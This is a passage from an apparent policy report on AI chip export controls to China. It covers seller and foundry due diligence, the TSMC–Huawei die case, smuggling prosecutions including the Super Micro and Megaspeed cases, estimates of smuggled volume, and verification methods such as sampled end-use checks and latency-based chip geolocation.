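The seller can then check whether the data center has enough power for the order. BIS advises sellers to get written confirmation from the data center that the buyer may operate there and that the site can run the equipment, and preferably to visit the site or send an independent auditor. Each server draws up to about 14 kilowatts, so 2,000 of them need roughly 37 megawatts with cooling. If the site has only 8 megawatts free, it can run about 430. The buyer may have a good explanation for the other 1,570, such as a second hall under construction.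 The seller can verify this and hold back those servers until the hall has power.

The hardest part is finding out who will use the computing power. The servers have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 576 million, 48 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule. Providing Chinese companies with just over 2 percent of that, or about 42 servers' worth, would need a license. The seller should therefore ask for the main customers' names and contracts. It would be odd for a new company spending $800 million to say it has no customers yet, because lenders usually want signed contracts first. If the main customer is a reseller, the seller has to ask the same questions about the reseller's customers.

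Finally, the seller can put the answers into the contract. BIS suggests a signed certificate naming the users and uses, and the buyer's promise to follow the EAR and require its own customers to do so. The seller could also reserve the right to inspect the servers and require the buyer to report new owners or large new customers.

These promises may be worth little if the buyer is a shell company that can close down overnight. Delivering the servers in batches should work better, because the seller can check that the first 400 are running in the right place before sending more.

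The seller should refuse the order if the buyer won't identify its ultimate parent, if the data center has never heard of the buyer, or if the supposed main customer doesn't exist. Shipping with such a warning sign unresolved could violate the EAR even without proof that the chips were going to China. A thin website or a short company history would not justify refusal. Where the evidence is only incomplete, the seller can explain its doubts in the license application and let BIS decide. Hiding those doubts would itself be a violation.

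### How Huawei got chips from TSMC

Checking customers is harder for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. A foundry needs to know who the customer is and what the chip can do, and a dishonest customer may lie about both.

The largest known case involves TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. US controls barred it from making such chips for Huawei without a license. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found silicon made by TSMC, Evertiq reported. The silicon matched a design that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered. TSMC informed the American and Taiwanese governments and stopped shipping to Sophgo.

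Sophgo was not on a US restricted list when it placed the order. Clarke reports in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* that Sophgo denied ever doing business with Huawei, directly or indirectly.

The researcher Lennart Heim estimated that TSMC had made almost 3 million chips matching the design, most of which probably went to Huawei. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million and that Huawei had all of them. These were dies, the bare pieces of silicon that go inside a finished chip. Huawei's later Ascend 910C uses two, so 2 million would be enough for about a million processors.

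A 910C reportedly performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 12,500. A million 910Cs would have the computing power of roughly 790,000 H100s, or about four-fifths of the total for the chips that BIS approved for sale to China between December 2025 and May 2026. Huawei won't have turned every die into a working processor, since some fail during assembly and each processor also needs scarce high-bandwidth memory. But a year after the original discovery, Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had found TSMC dies in several samples of the 910C.

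Industry insiders quoted by DIGITIMES said TSMC asked new customers for detailed documents on products and supply chains in sensitive areas, and turned away many Chinese companies. But such documents are little help if the customer is dishonest.

TechSpot argues that TSMC could not have known the chips were for Huawei, but should have been suspicious. The design was complex, expensive and meant for AI, while Sophgo was a small company known mostly for its links to Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining equipment. This distinction is hard to maintain under the EAR, because knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and enough suspicious facts can amount to that awareness.

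### Presuming that a chip is restricted

BIS responded in January 2025 by adding Sophgo and related companies to the Entity List and changing what foundries have to prove. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (BIS, 2025) explains that the agency's earlier warning sign for foundries had been too easy to avoid. That sign applied to products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but a chip with fewer transistors can still exceed the performance limits.

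A customer could also deceive a foundry by ordering a modest-looking die and having another company package it into a more powerful product. Contracts could prevent the foundry from examining the design files, and even with the files it can be hard to work out how fast a chip will run.

Under the January 2025 rule, the foundry has to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs to 3A090.a, the most tightly controlled class. "Advanced" here covers manufacturing processes of the 16- and 14-nanometer generation or newer. The foundry must also presume that the chip is for data centers, ArentFox Schiff notes, so a customer can't escape the controls just by calling it a gaming chip. The rule gave foundries and the companies that package chips three ways to overcome the presumption:

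- **The designer is approved or authorized.** Approval comes from a government committee that considers, among other things, the designer's compliance record and its relationships with foreign companies, according to Wilson Sonsini. Authorized status is a temporary alternative for designers that meet set criteria.
- **The foundry checks the chip.** It packages the chip itself and confirms that the finished product is below a transistor limit, normally 30 billion.
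- **An approved packaging company checks the chip** against the same limit.

BIS chose the manufacturing process and the transistor count as criteria because companies in the supply chain can check them without relying on the designer's performance claims. These criteria would have made the Sophgo order much harder to place. Each die in the 910C measures about 665 square millimeters, according to Epoch AI. At the density usually quoted for TSMC's process, roughly 90 million transistors per square millimeter, a die of that size would hold about 60 billion transistors, twice the limit. TSMC could therefore have seen that the chip required a license without knowing anything about Huawei.

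A Chinese company could still avoid the controls by setting up a designer in Southeast Asia, dividing its product into chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors each, and having them made in Taiwan or South Korea. The South Korean reporter 이 (2026) writes in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the November 2026 change is meant to stop this. If the designer or its ultimate parent is in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country, or in one of the five countries BIS added, a check by the foundry or the packaging company is no longer enough. The designer itself must be approved or authorized. Otherwise, the foundry must treat the chip as 3A090.a and get a license wherever the rules require one for that class.

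The change also burdens honest small designers. Until November, a Singapore company with a 10-billion-transistor chip for network equipment could have it made after a fairly simple count of its transistors. The company now needs a full company review, or possibly a license, even though its chip may be far below the performance limits. 이 reports that small and medium-sized designers had been the main users of the count-based checks. South Korea could also lose some business, since 6 of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean.

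Approval has been slow to replace the temporary arrangement. In April 2026, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the application deadline from 13 April to 31 December, partly to give the agency more time to process applications. After the deadline, applicants can keep authorized status for only 180 days. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025), foundries that serve authorized designers must also investigate them further and file regular reports.

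### More duties and less help

Companies have complained that BIS is asking more of them while giving them less explanation of what it expects. Government training and outreach have slowed as penalties have risen, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*. The law firm Hughes Hubbard read the May 2025 guidance as preparation for more cases based on "high probability", which would make clear advice more valuable.

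BIS's estimates of the burden on applicants look low. When it extended the deadline for chip designers, it expected 75 more requests for advisory opinions and 38 hours of extra work in total, or about half an hour per request. That might be enough time to fill in a form, but tracing the owners of the invented Singapore company and visiting its data center could take weeks.

Unlike Nvidia, a data center operator in Johor with 30 employees probably can't afford a large compliance department. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) calls for keeping compliance manageable for companies while BIS concentrates on enforcement. BIS could do some of this cheaply by publishing examples of how a seller resolved a warning sign, or by saying how far up a chain of investment funds a seller has to look. Very precise instructions would show smugglers exactly which documents to forge. But a seller that can't tell when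 it has checked a customer enough may turn away every new Southeast Asian buyer, which works against the aim of selling American technology widely.

### What private checks can't catch

A buyer can split an order among suppliers, just as it can split a rental among data centers. Ten sellers may each find that 200 servers fit the site, without knowing that the other nine orders name the same data hall. BIS could compare the license applications, but a private company has no right to see its competitors' sales.

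The checks also depend on records that other people produce. A lawyer can supply a shareholder who owns the company only on paper, and a data center manager can sign a false confirmation for a bribe. A seller's own employees may help with the deception to earn a commission, as US prosecutors have alleged in several smuggling cases.

Foundries are further from the final user than server makers are. DIGITIMES noted that some designers that can't open an account with TSMC go through design service companies instead, which puts another business between the foundry and whoever wants the chip. TSMC has acknowledged that it can't guarantee its chips won't reach forbidden users, according to *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up* in Tom's Hardware.

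Even a perfect check before the sale only establishes who the buyer is at that time. An honest data center company can run short of money a year later and sell its servers to a stranger, and the original seller may never find out.

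## How restricted chips have reached China

US prosecutors have brought a series of smuggling cases since 2025, and most of the alleged schemes are similar. A company allowed to buy advanced chips orders them and states in writing that it will use them itself. The goods then go to Southeast Asia, where they are repacked and sent on to China.

The evidence is stronger in some cases than in others. In a complaint or an indictment, prosecutors set out what they believe they can prove, and the law presumes the defendants innocent. A defendant who pleads guilty admits the crime, which leads to a conviction, but the plea doesn't decide the case against anyone else.

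| Case | Goods and value | Route | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa | 400 A100s; $3.89 million in payments | Malaysia and Thailand | Charges, November 2025 |
| Operation Gatekeeper | H100s and H200s; at least $160 million exported or attempted | Singapore and Malaysia | Guilty pleas by one man and his company; charges against two other men |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | 1,250 servers ordered, 750 of them for about $170 million | Thailand | Charges, March 2026; neither sale went through |
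| Super Micro | Servers; $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million diverted in a few weeks | Taiwan, then elsewhere in Southeast Asia | One guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, two fugitives |
| Earthmade | Servers; $300 million | Malaysia | Charges, October 2026 |

### Operation Gatekeeper

Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman from Missouri City, Texas, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. The government announced the pleas in December as part of an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. The U.S. Department of Justice says Hsu and others illegally shipped or tried to ship Nvidia H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million from October 2024 to May 2025.

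Failed attempts account for most of that sum. Covering Katy, a local Texas news site, reported from court documents that Hao Global bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of chips from a supplier in North Carolina and paid $53 million. Prosecutors estimated that about $50 million worth reached China. That would be about 1,700 chips at around $30,000 each. Reports such as TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips* present the full figure as the amount smuggled.

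Hsu sent the chips through Singapore and Malaysia with false shipping papers. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that the labels described them as "adapter modules" and "computer servers". The Dallas Express reported that more than $50 million arrived from China by wire transfer, and federal authorities seized over $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash.

The US attorney in Houston, Nicholas Ganjei, called Hao Global a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources". BIS tells sellers to ask how a buyer will power and cool its AI chips. A company with so few assets would probably have struggled to explain how it would do that for $160 million worth of chips, so a supplier could have noticed the problem.

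According to Arnold & Porter (2025), prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, a Canadian citizen who ran an IT services company in Virginia, with conspiring to violate the export control laws. They charged Fanyue "Tom" Gong, a Chinese national who owned a technology company in New York, with conspiring to smuggle goods. Investigators found that people in the network had put the brand name "SANDKYAN" on Nvidia chips, so an officer reading the label would not have seen a product known to need a license.

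The announcement came the same day President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China. CyberScoop contrasted his decision with investigators' sworn statements, which described the smuggled H100s and H200s as among the most sensitive technologies under US export law. The decision doesn't legally contradict the case, because Hsu had no license and an H200 still needs one under the January 2026 rule. But a defense lawyer could use the contrast to try to sway a jury.

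### An order that fell through

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges that Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English began working together around May 2023 to buy servers from a California company in the names of Thai businesses. The case involves a great deal of money, but no chips were delivered.

In October 2023, English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, supposedly for a company in Thailand. Six hundred of them contained a chip that required a license for export to China. English signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 made a partial payment of more than $20 million.

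Then the seller began a compliance review, and English asked it to add Zheng and Kelly to the email thread. The seller noticed that Zheng's company was in China and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was on the thread. The chipmaker tried but failed to verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale never went through.

English allegedly came back to the same seller in April 2024 with a different Thai company and an order for 500 more servers, but that attempt also failed.

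If the messages that investigators obtained are genuine and complete, they are hard to explain innocently. When Kelly told the group that a supplier wanted details about English's company and its customers, English replied, "I fake these weeks ago." Kelly later mentioned customers in China in a draft message to recruit partners, and Zheng advised, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA".

Private checks by both the server seller and the chipmaker worked in this case, partly because the buyers all but revealed their Chinese partner to the compliance department. Being turned down had little immediate effect on the buyers. They could try again six months later under another name, and the charges came almost two years after that.

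### The Super Micro servers

In the largest case, federal prosecutors in Manhattan in March 2026 charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of a server maker; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors did not name the company, but Reuters and the Associated Press identified it as Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia chips.

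The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They had executives of a Southeast Asian company order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to the buyer. The buyer then had a logistics company repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. False documents given to Super Micro's compliance staff listed the Southeast Asian company as the end user.

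The Southeast Asian company in this case bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Dennis mistakenly treats the $510 million as the total diverted, but it covers only those few weeks. The $2.5 billion is closer to an upper limit on what this one buyer could have passed on.

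At $300,000 to $400,000 for a server with eight chips, $510 million buys roughly 1,300 to 1,700 servers, or 10,000 to 14,000 chips. The AI Diffusion Rule may have influenced the timing. Companies were due to start complying with its limits on Southeast Asia on 15 May 2025, so anyone with a working route had a reason to use it before then.

When Super Micro audited the buyer in August 2025, the defendants had allegedly filled the storage sites with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working copies of the real machines, which were already in China. Some of the dummies later stood in a rented warehouse for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker preparing them, using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers so they could move them onto the dummies and their boxes.

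An auditor who only counts boxes and reads serial numbers can be fooled by a warehouse full of empty server casings, which is a concern for anyone who relies on site visits. Asking to see the servers switched on would have been a much better test. The need for better checks is also one of the arguments for chips that can report their own location. A customer can reasonably keep spare servers in storage for a while, but $2.5 billion worth is hard to explain as spares.

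Prosecutors allege that Liaw pressed compliance staff who raised concerns to "speed up their compliance review", according to the Associated Press story in Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026). Most compliance checks focus on the customer and aren't designed for a case in which a co-founder of the seller is allegedly helping the customer lie.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate the export control laws. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which blames "three rogue individuals" for getting around its controls.

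### Tampa, Los Angeles and Taiwan

The other cases are less well documented. Dennis summarizes two of them from charging documents. One involves Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, that did no real estate business despite its name. It allegedly shipped 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand and received $3.89 million in wire payments from China. Federal agents stopped a further shipment of 50 H200s.

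On 1 October 2026 prosecutors brought a case over Earthmade Computer, a California reseller run by Greg Lui. They allege that the company sent servers from Los Angeles to China through Kuala Lumpur. They put the scheme's value at $300 million, of which $176 million moved by wire.

Taiwan has also opened its first criminal case over AI chip smuggling. In May 2026, its authorities raided 12 locations and sought to detain three people accused of using forged documents to send Nvidia servers to mainland China, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026). The case matters because so many servers pass through Taiwan, where American agents can't freely inspect warehouses.

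### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, bought Nvidia-based equipment worth at least $4.8 billion from June 2024 to February 2026, according to trade records cited in YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026). US officials have suspected for two years that some of the equipment ended up in China. As of 8 December 2026 nobody had charged the company, which describes its business as "legitimate and lawful".

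The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reports that the Commerce and Justice Departments published an outline of the inquiry into Megaspeed on 16 November 2026. Commerce began investigating in 2024 and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and federal agents visited the company in Singapore and interviewed Alice Huang, who ran it. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

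Singapore police confirmed in October 2025 that they were investigating whether Megaspeed had broken Singapore law. The legal question differs from the American one because Singapore does not enforce US export controls. A company that lied to a supplier there might have committed fraud under local law, regardless of where the servers went.

Super Micro had become wary of Megaspeed before Nvidia did, and placed a compliance hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025. Much of the December 2026 indictment concerns what Liaw allegedly did about that hold.

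On 8 December prosecutors added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman, as a defendant in the Super Micro case. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), Attorney General Todd Blanche alleged that Shao "coordinated the shipment of Nvidia GPUs to China" and used front companies to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. Shao is a fugitive, probably in China.

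Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) summarizes the indictment and Associated Press reporting, including the indictment's most specific claim about evasion. Sun allegedly told Liaw that Megaspeed could not become a customer because it would fail the company's compliance checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 Nvidia servers on Shao's behalf, and wrote in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed. If the allegation is true, Japan was a clever choice because it is a close ally with good export controls, and few compliance officers would question an order from there.

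Prosecutors now allege that Megaspeed presents itself as a lawful cloud provider but also helps divert Nvidia technology to China, Gulf News reports. *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, calls the case the most direct link so far between Megaspeed and illegal diversion. Prosecutors describe Shao as the owner of an affiliated company who acted on Megaspeed's behalf, though some headlines call Shao a Megaspeed executive.

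None of this shows how much of the $4.8 billion worth of equipment went to China. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, could have had a lawful reason to buy that much, since renting Chinese customers chips located outside China was mostly legal until the November 2026 rule on remote access. It may have run most of its servers in Southeast Asia, as it said, and also passed some on. The trade records run until February 2026, eight months after Nvidia stopped selling to the company. If equipment kept arriving throughout that time, either earlier orders took a long time to deliver or somebody else was supplying it.

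Nvidia told the US financial regulator in early December that it would file its quarterly report late because it was examining possible export control violations and reviewing its disclosures after the hearings in Congress.

### Did officials slow the inquiry?

Megaspeed became a political issue in November 2026, when Alice Huang's connection to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation), became public. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was moving Nvidia technology to China. Cabinet members rarely make such accusations about each other's departments. Bessent's department helped write the remote access rule, so the remark may also reflect a fight over who controls the policy.

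Commerce officials allegedly restricted their own investigators. YAC News, an activist outlet relying on newspaper reports, writes that in 2025 agents on the case were told to clear all contact with Nvidia through Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. A few weeks earlier, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had phoned Kessler.

BIS replied that it "conducts all enforcement strictly by the book". A Commerce official added that Kessler had told the agents the same thing and had not directed them to share information with Nvidia. Nvidia said Teter called to provide information, understand the requirements and help stop illegal shipments. The department has not said who gave the instruction.

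The sequence of events doesn't prove much. The call may have had nothing to do with the instruction, and an agency might want one senior person to handle a company as important as Nvidia. It would be more telling if agents had asked to interview someone at Nvidia and Kessler had refused or taken weeks to answer, but there is no public evidence of that.

### What Jensen Huang has said

Huang used to deny the problem, telling reporters in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that Nvidia's Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and won't fit in a backpack. Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) reports that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks quoted this remark in a March 2026 letter asking the Commerce Department to investigate whether Huang's statements had misled officials deciding on Nvidia's export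 licenses.

The argument about weight was weak even at the time, because it holds for a full Grace Blackwell rack but not for smaller servers. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, and a freight company can move a few hundred without attracting attention. Hsu was shipping chips to China until May 2025, and prosecutors say $510 million worth of Super Micro servers went there that same spring.

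By June 2026 Huang was instead arguing that smuggling happened, but that data centers built on smuggled products were a dead end because Nvidia would not repair or support them. This argument has some merit, since the newest racks are complicated, liquid-cooled machines and large training clusters break down constantly. Yet the same Next Web article reported that a server with Nvidia's B300 chips cost roughly $1 million on China's grey market, nearly double the American list price, which buyers wouldn't pay if the servers didn't work.

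At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang accepted that smuggled computers with Nvidia chips were reaching China. He said Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, but promised to "get to the bottom" of it. The new indictment came five days later.

The two are less contradictory than some coverage suggested. Huang was speaking about what Nvidia had found, and prosecutors can obtain text messages and bank records that Nvidia can't. Blanche said on 6 December that the Justice Department had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. How thoroughly Nvidia looked is a harder question for the company. It stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 because it had doubts about the firm, but a year and a half later it was still promising to find out what had happened.

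### How many chips in total?

The best-known estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

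That range is very wide because Grunewald and Fist had to work from public evidence, such as press reports about individual deals, and then estimate how much of the trade those reports had missed. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from that second step.

The court cases provide a rough cross-check. The calculation below uses the same server prices as before and counts only goods that reached China or allegedly did. For Earthmade, it counts the whole $300 million worth as having arrived, which is probably an overestimate.

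| Case | Value | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, April and May 2025 only | $510 million | 10,000 to 14,000 |
| Earthmade | $300 million | 6,000 to 8,000 |
| Gatekeeper, Hsu's deliveries | $50 million | 1,700 |
| Tampa | $3.89 million | 400 |
| Total | about $860 million | 18,000 to 24,000 |

If everything the Southeast Asian company bought from Super Micro went to China, the total would rise to between 58,000 and 77,000 chips. Dennis totals the same four cases at $974 million, but that figure includes Hsu's unsuccessful purchases.

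Now suppose that the true number of chips in these cases is 20,000. If prosecutors have found half of all smuggling, the total is 40,000. If they have found a twentieth of it, the total is 400,000. Both answers fit comfortably inside the CNAS range, and nobody knows which share is right. (The years don't match either, since most of these shipments took place in 2025.)

Another way to estimate the number of smuggled chips is to start from sales and look for chips that never arrived where they should have. Megaspeed's $4.8 billion would buy roughly 100,000 to 130,000 chips if all of it were spent on servers. Counting all of them as smuggled, rather than none, would raise an estimate for the whole trade by about as much as the CNAS middle figure. Nvidia's accounts don't help at this scale, because 140,000 chips at $30,000 each would be worth $4.2 billion, less than 4 percent of the company's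 data center sales in the fiscal year that covers most of 2024.

A grey-market price of nearly twice the American one shows that advanced chips are scarce in China and that smuggling them is risky or expensive. It doesn't show how many are smuggled, since the price could be high either because few servers are getting through or because demand exceeds even a large supply.

Despite this uncertainty, smuggling was probably not the largest source of foreign computing power for Chinese companies in 2026. They rented an estimated 1 million H100s' worth of computing power abroad that year. Smuggling that much at the annual rate of CNAS's middle estimate would take seven years if the chips were mostly H100s, or about three years if they were B200s, which have more than twice the TPP. Smuggled chips do have an advantage for the buyer, because no foreign operator or government can switch them off.

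### What prosecutors are likely to miss

The cases are good evidence of how chips are smuggled. Separate groups allegedly used front companies, false end-user statements and the same few transit countries, and investigators have messages, invoices and camera footage that support at least part of this. The cases also show that one route can carry hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers in a few weeks.

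These cases are poor evidence of how common each smuggling method is. Every American case described here involves a US company as seller or exporter, and most have a defendant living in the United States. We would expect this whatever methods smugglers used, because those are the people American agents can watch and arrest. A Malaysian firm that buys servers from an Asian manufacturer, pays through a bank in Hong Kong and sells them to a stranger in Shenzhen may break the same US rules without leaving any trace in the United States. Taiwan brought its first prosecution only in 2026.

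A single case also accounts for most of the total. Without the Super Micro servers, the $860 million in the table would fall to about $350 million. One more investigation of that size would raise the known volume by about 60 percent, but the increase might only mean that BIS and the Justice Department had assigned more agents to smuggling cases, not that smuggling had surged.

The charges also come long after the events. Prosecutors charged Zheng, Kelly and English in March 2026, almost three years after the three allegedly began their work in May 2023, when the H100 was Nvidia's best chip. With a similar delay, charges over a scheme that began in December 2026 would come in autumn 2029.

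## Finding out where exported chips are

To catch smuggling sooner, BIS or the seller has to notice when chips are no longer where the buyer said they would be.

### Records and tips

The easiest evidence to collect is paperwork that companies already have to produce. Before a shipment leaves the United States, the exporter electronically files its contents, quantity and recipient. BIS can compare this filing with the license, the invoice, the carrier's tracking data and the receiving warehouse's log. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends doing this for a random sample of chips and following each one from the manufacturer to its final site.

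Chips get harder to trace with each resale. Some buyers order directly from Nvidia, some from server makers such as Dell, and others from small resellers supplied by a few large distributors. Once a foreign company owns the chips, the records are abroad and often inaccessible. A forged end-user statement can also match every other document in the file. Avellar and Grunewald therefore expect document checks to work mainly on direct sales by US companies, and only against smugglers of low to moderate skill.

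Export records also show how much a company has received over the years, which may differ from what it has now. BIS has required data centers that it approved in advance to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but its general record-keeping rules don't cover inventories.

Tips can reveal smuggling that doesn't show up in the paperwork, because moving hundreds of servers takes warehouse workers, drivers and clerks, any of whom could report it. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal exports to BIS, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. Rewards cost little compared with inspections. But BIS can't choose where tips come from, and the lack of a tip about a data center is almost no evidence that its chips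 are still there.

### How an end-use check works

BIS calls its site visits end-use checks. Officials make some before deciding on a license, to see whether the buyer exists and could use the goods, and others after delivery, to see whether the goods arrived and the buyer is using them as promised. The visitor is often one of the few BIS officers posted at US embassies.

The host government normally has to agree to a visit, and in China the Commerce Ministry arranges it. Since October 2022, BIS has been able to put pressure on governments that stall. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can start adding the company to its Unverified List, which takes away license exceptions. After another 60 days, it can start moving the company to the Entity List.

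Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the company first send the inspectors its license, a list of serial numbers, a plan of the racks and the names of the staff who will meet them. At the site, the inspectors would then compare a random sample of chips with the list, photograph them and report any differences.

In the Super Micro case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm when inspectors saw the dummy servers, according to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check everyone's identity against the names sent in advance and to look for tampered labels.

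Even a careful inspection shows only what is at a site that day. The buyer can sell the servers the following week, or use advance notice of a visit to borrow machines from another site. Inspectors also tend to see only the places a company has declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, concentrated on declared facilities in the 1980s and missed Iraq's secret weapons program.

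### Why 59 chips can be enough

Inspectors don't have to look at every chip. Suppose that 5 percent of a large shipment is missing. If an inspector picks one serial number at random, there is a 95 percent chance that the chip is there. The chance that 59 randomly chosen chips are all there is:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

So the inspector has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. The same number of checks works equally well for a shipment of 10,000 chips and one of 100,000, but the number needed rises quickly if only a few chips are missing.

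| Share of chips missing | Random checks needed for a 95 percent chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 5 percent | 59 |
| 10 percent | 29 |
| 20 percent | 14 |
| 50 percent | 5 |

A clean result therefore doesn't prove that everything is in place. If 160 chips are missing from an order of 16,000, a check of 59 will miss the problem more than half the time.

The inspector also has to spread the checks across many servers, because AI chips often come eight to a server and a smuggler would normally sell whole servers. If 5 percent of the servers are gone, an inspector who reads every serial number in eight servers checks 64 chips but has only a 34 percent chance of finding that any are missing. Checking one chip in each of 59 servers is much more likely to reveal missing servers.

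None of this works if the buyer chooses which chips to show. A buyer that has sold 800 of its 16,000 chips still has 15,200 real ones, so it can show the inspector 59 of them, or 5,000, and every one will pass. The same thing happens if the inspector accepts that certain racks are closed for maintenance, or checks whichever boxes are nearest the door.

The inspector has to draw the sample of chips from the seller's complete list of serial numbers. A chip that the buyer can't produce counts as missing until the buyer explains where it is. Because serial-number stickers are easy to move, the inspector should also have the server switched on and verify the chip's identity electronically.

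### Proof from the buyer

BIS can also make the buyer do more of the checking. The simplest way is to require a regular signed statement that all the chips are still in place, which costs almost nothing but is worth little if the buyer is dishonest. Avellar and Grunewald discuss two stronger versions.

In a video inspection, staff carry a camera through the data center while a remote auditor tells them which rack to open or which code to hold up. The staff cannot predict these instructions, so a prerecorded video would not match them. Software that generates convincing video in real time is a more serious threat, so the auditor would also want a camera that cryptographically signs its footage.

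BIS could also ask buyers to send in particular chips for inspection. The buyer would have 24 to 48 hours to send them to a US embassy or consulate, where staff would check and return them. Avellar and Grunewald argue that this would be a small burden because data centers replace broken chips anyway. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year.

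That argument depends on how many chips BIS asks for. At the same rate, a data center with 16,000 chips would replace about 72 a year, so a single request for 59 would nearly double that year's work. The deadline is also less strict than it looks, since a flight from Shanghai to Singapore takes under six hours. The smuggler's main difficulty would be getting a particular chip back from whoever bought it.

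### Timing a signed reply

A chip can also provide evidence of its location. Advanced AI chips contain a unique secret key for proving their identity. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The server then checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. They have to go to the chip and back, so a round trip of one millisecond means that the chip is at most about 100 kilometers away:

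maximum distance in km ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

The chip is usually much closer than this maximum, because cables take detours and both signing and the equipment along the way add delays. If a chip needs 20 milliseconds to sign, the maximum grows by 2,000 kilometers, so signing has to be fast for the result to be useful.

Suppose a buyer declares that a chip is in Singapore, and BIS requires it to reply to a landmark server there within 5 milliseconds. A chip in a Singapore data center could do so if it signs its reply quickly. If the chip is actually in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, its reply will take at least 38 milliseconds, and probably much longer over real cables, so it will fail the check.

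The smuggler can make the chip look farther away by delaying its replies, but passing the test requires the chip to look close. A relay computer in Singapore doesn't help either, because it would have to forward each message to Shanghai and wait for the answer. The smuggler also can't store answers in Singapore in advance, because nobody knows which random number will come next.

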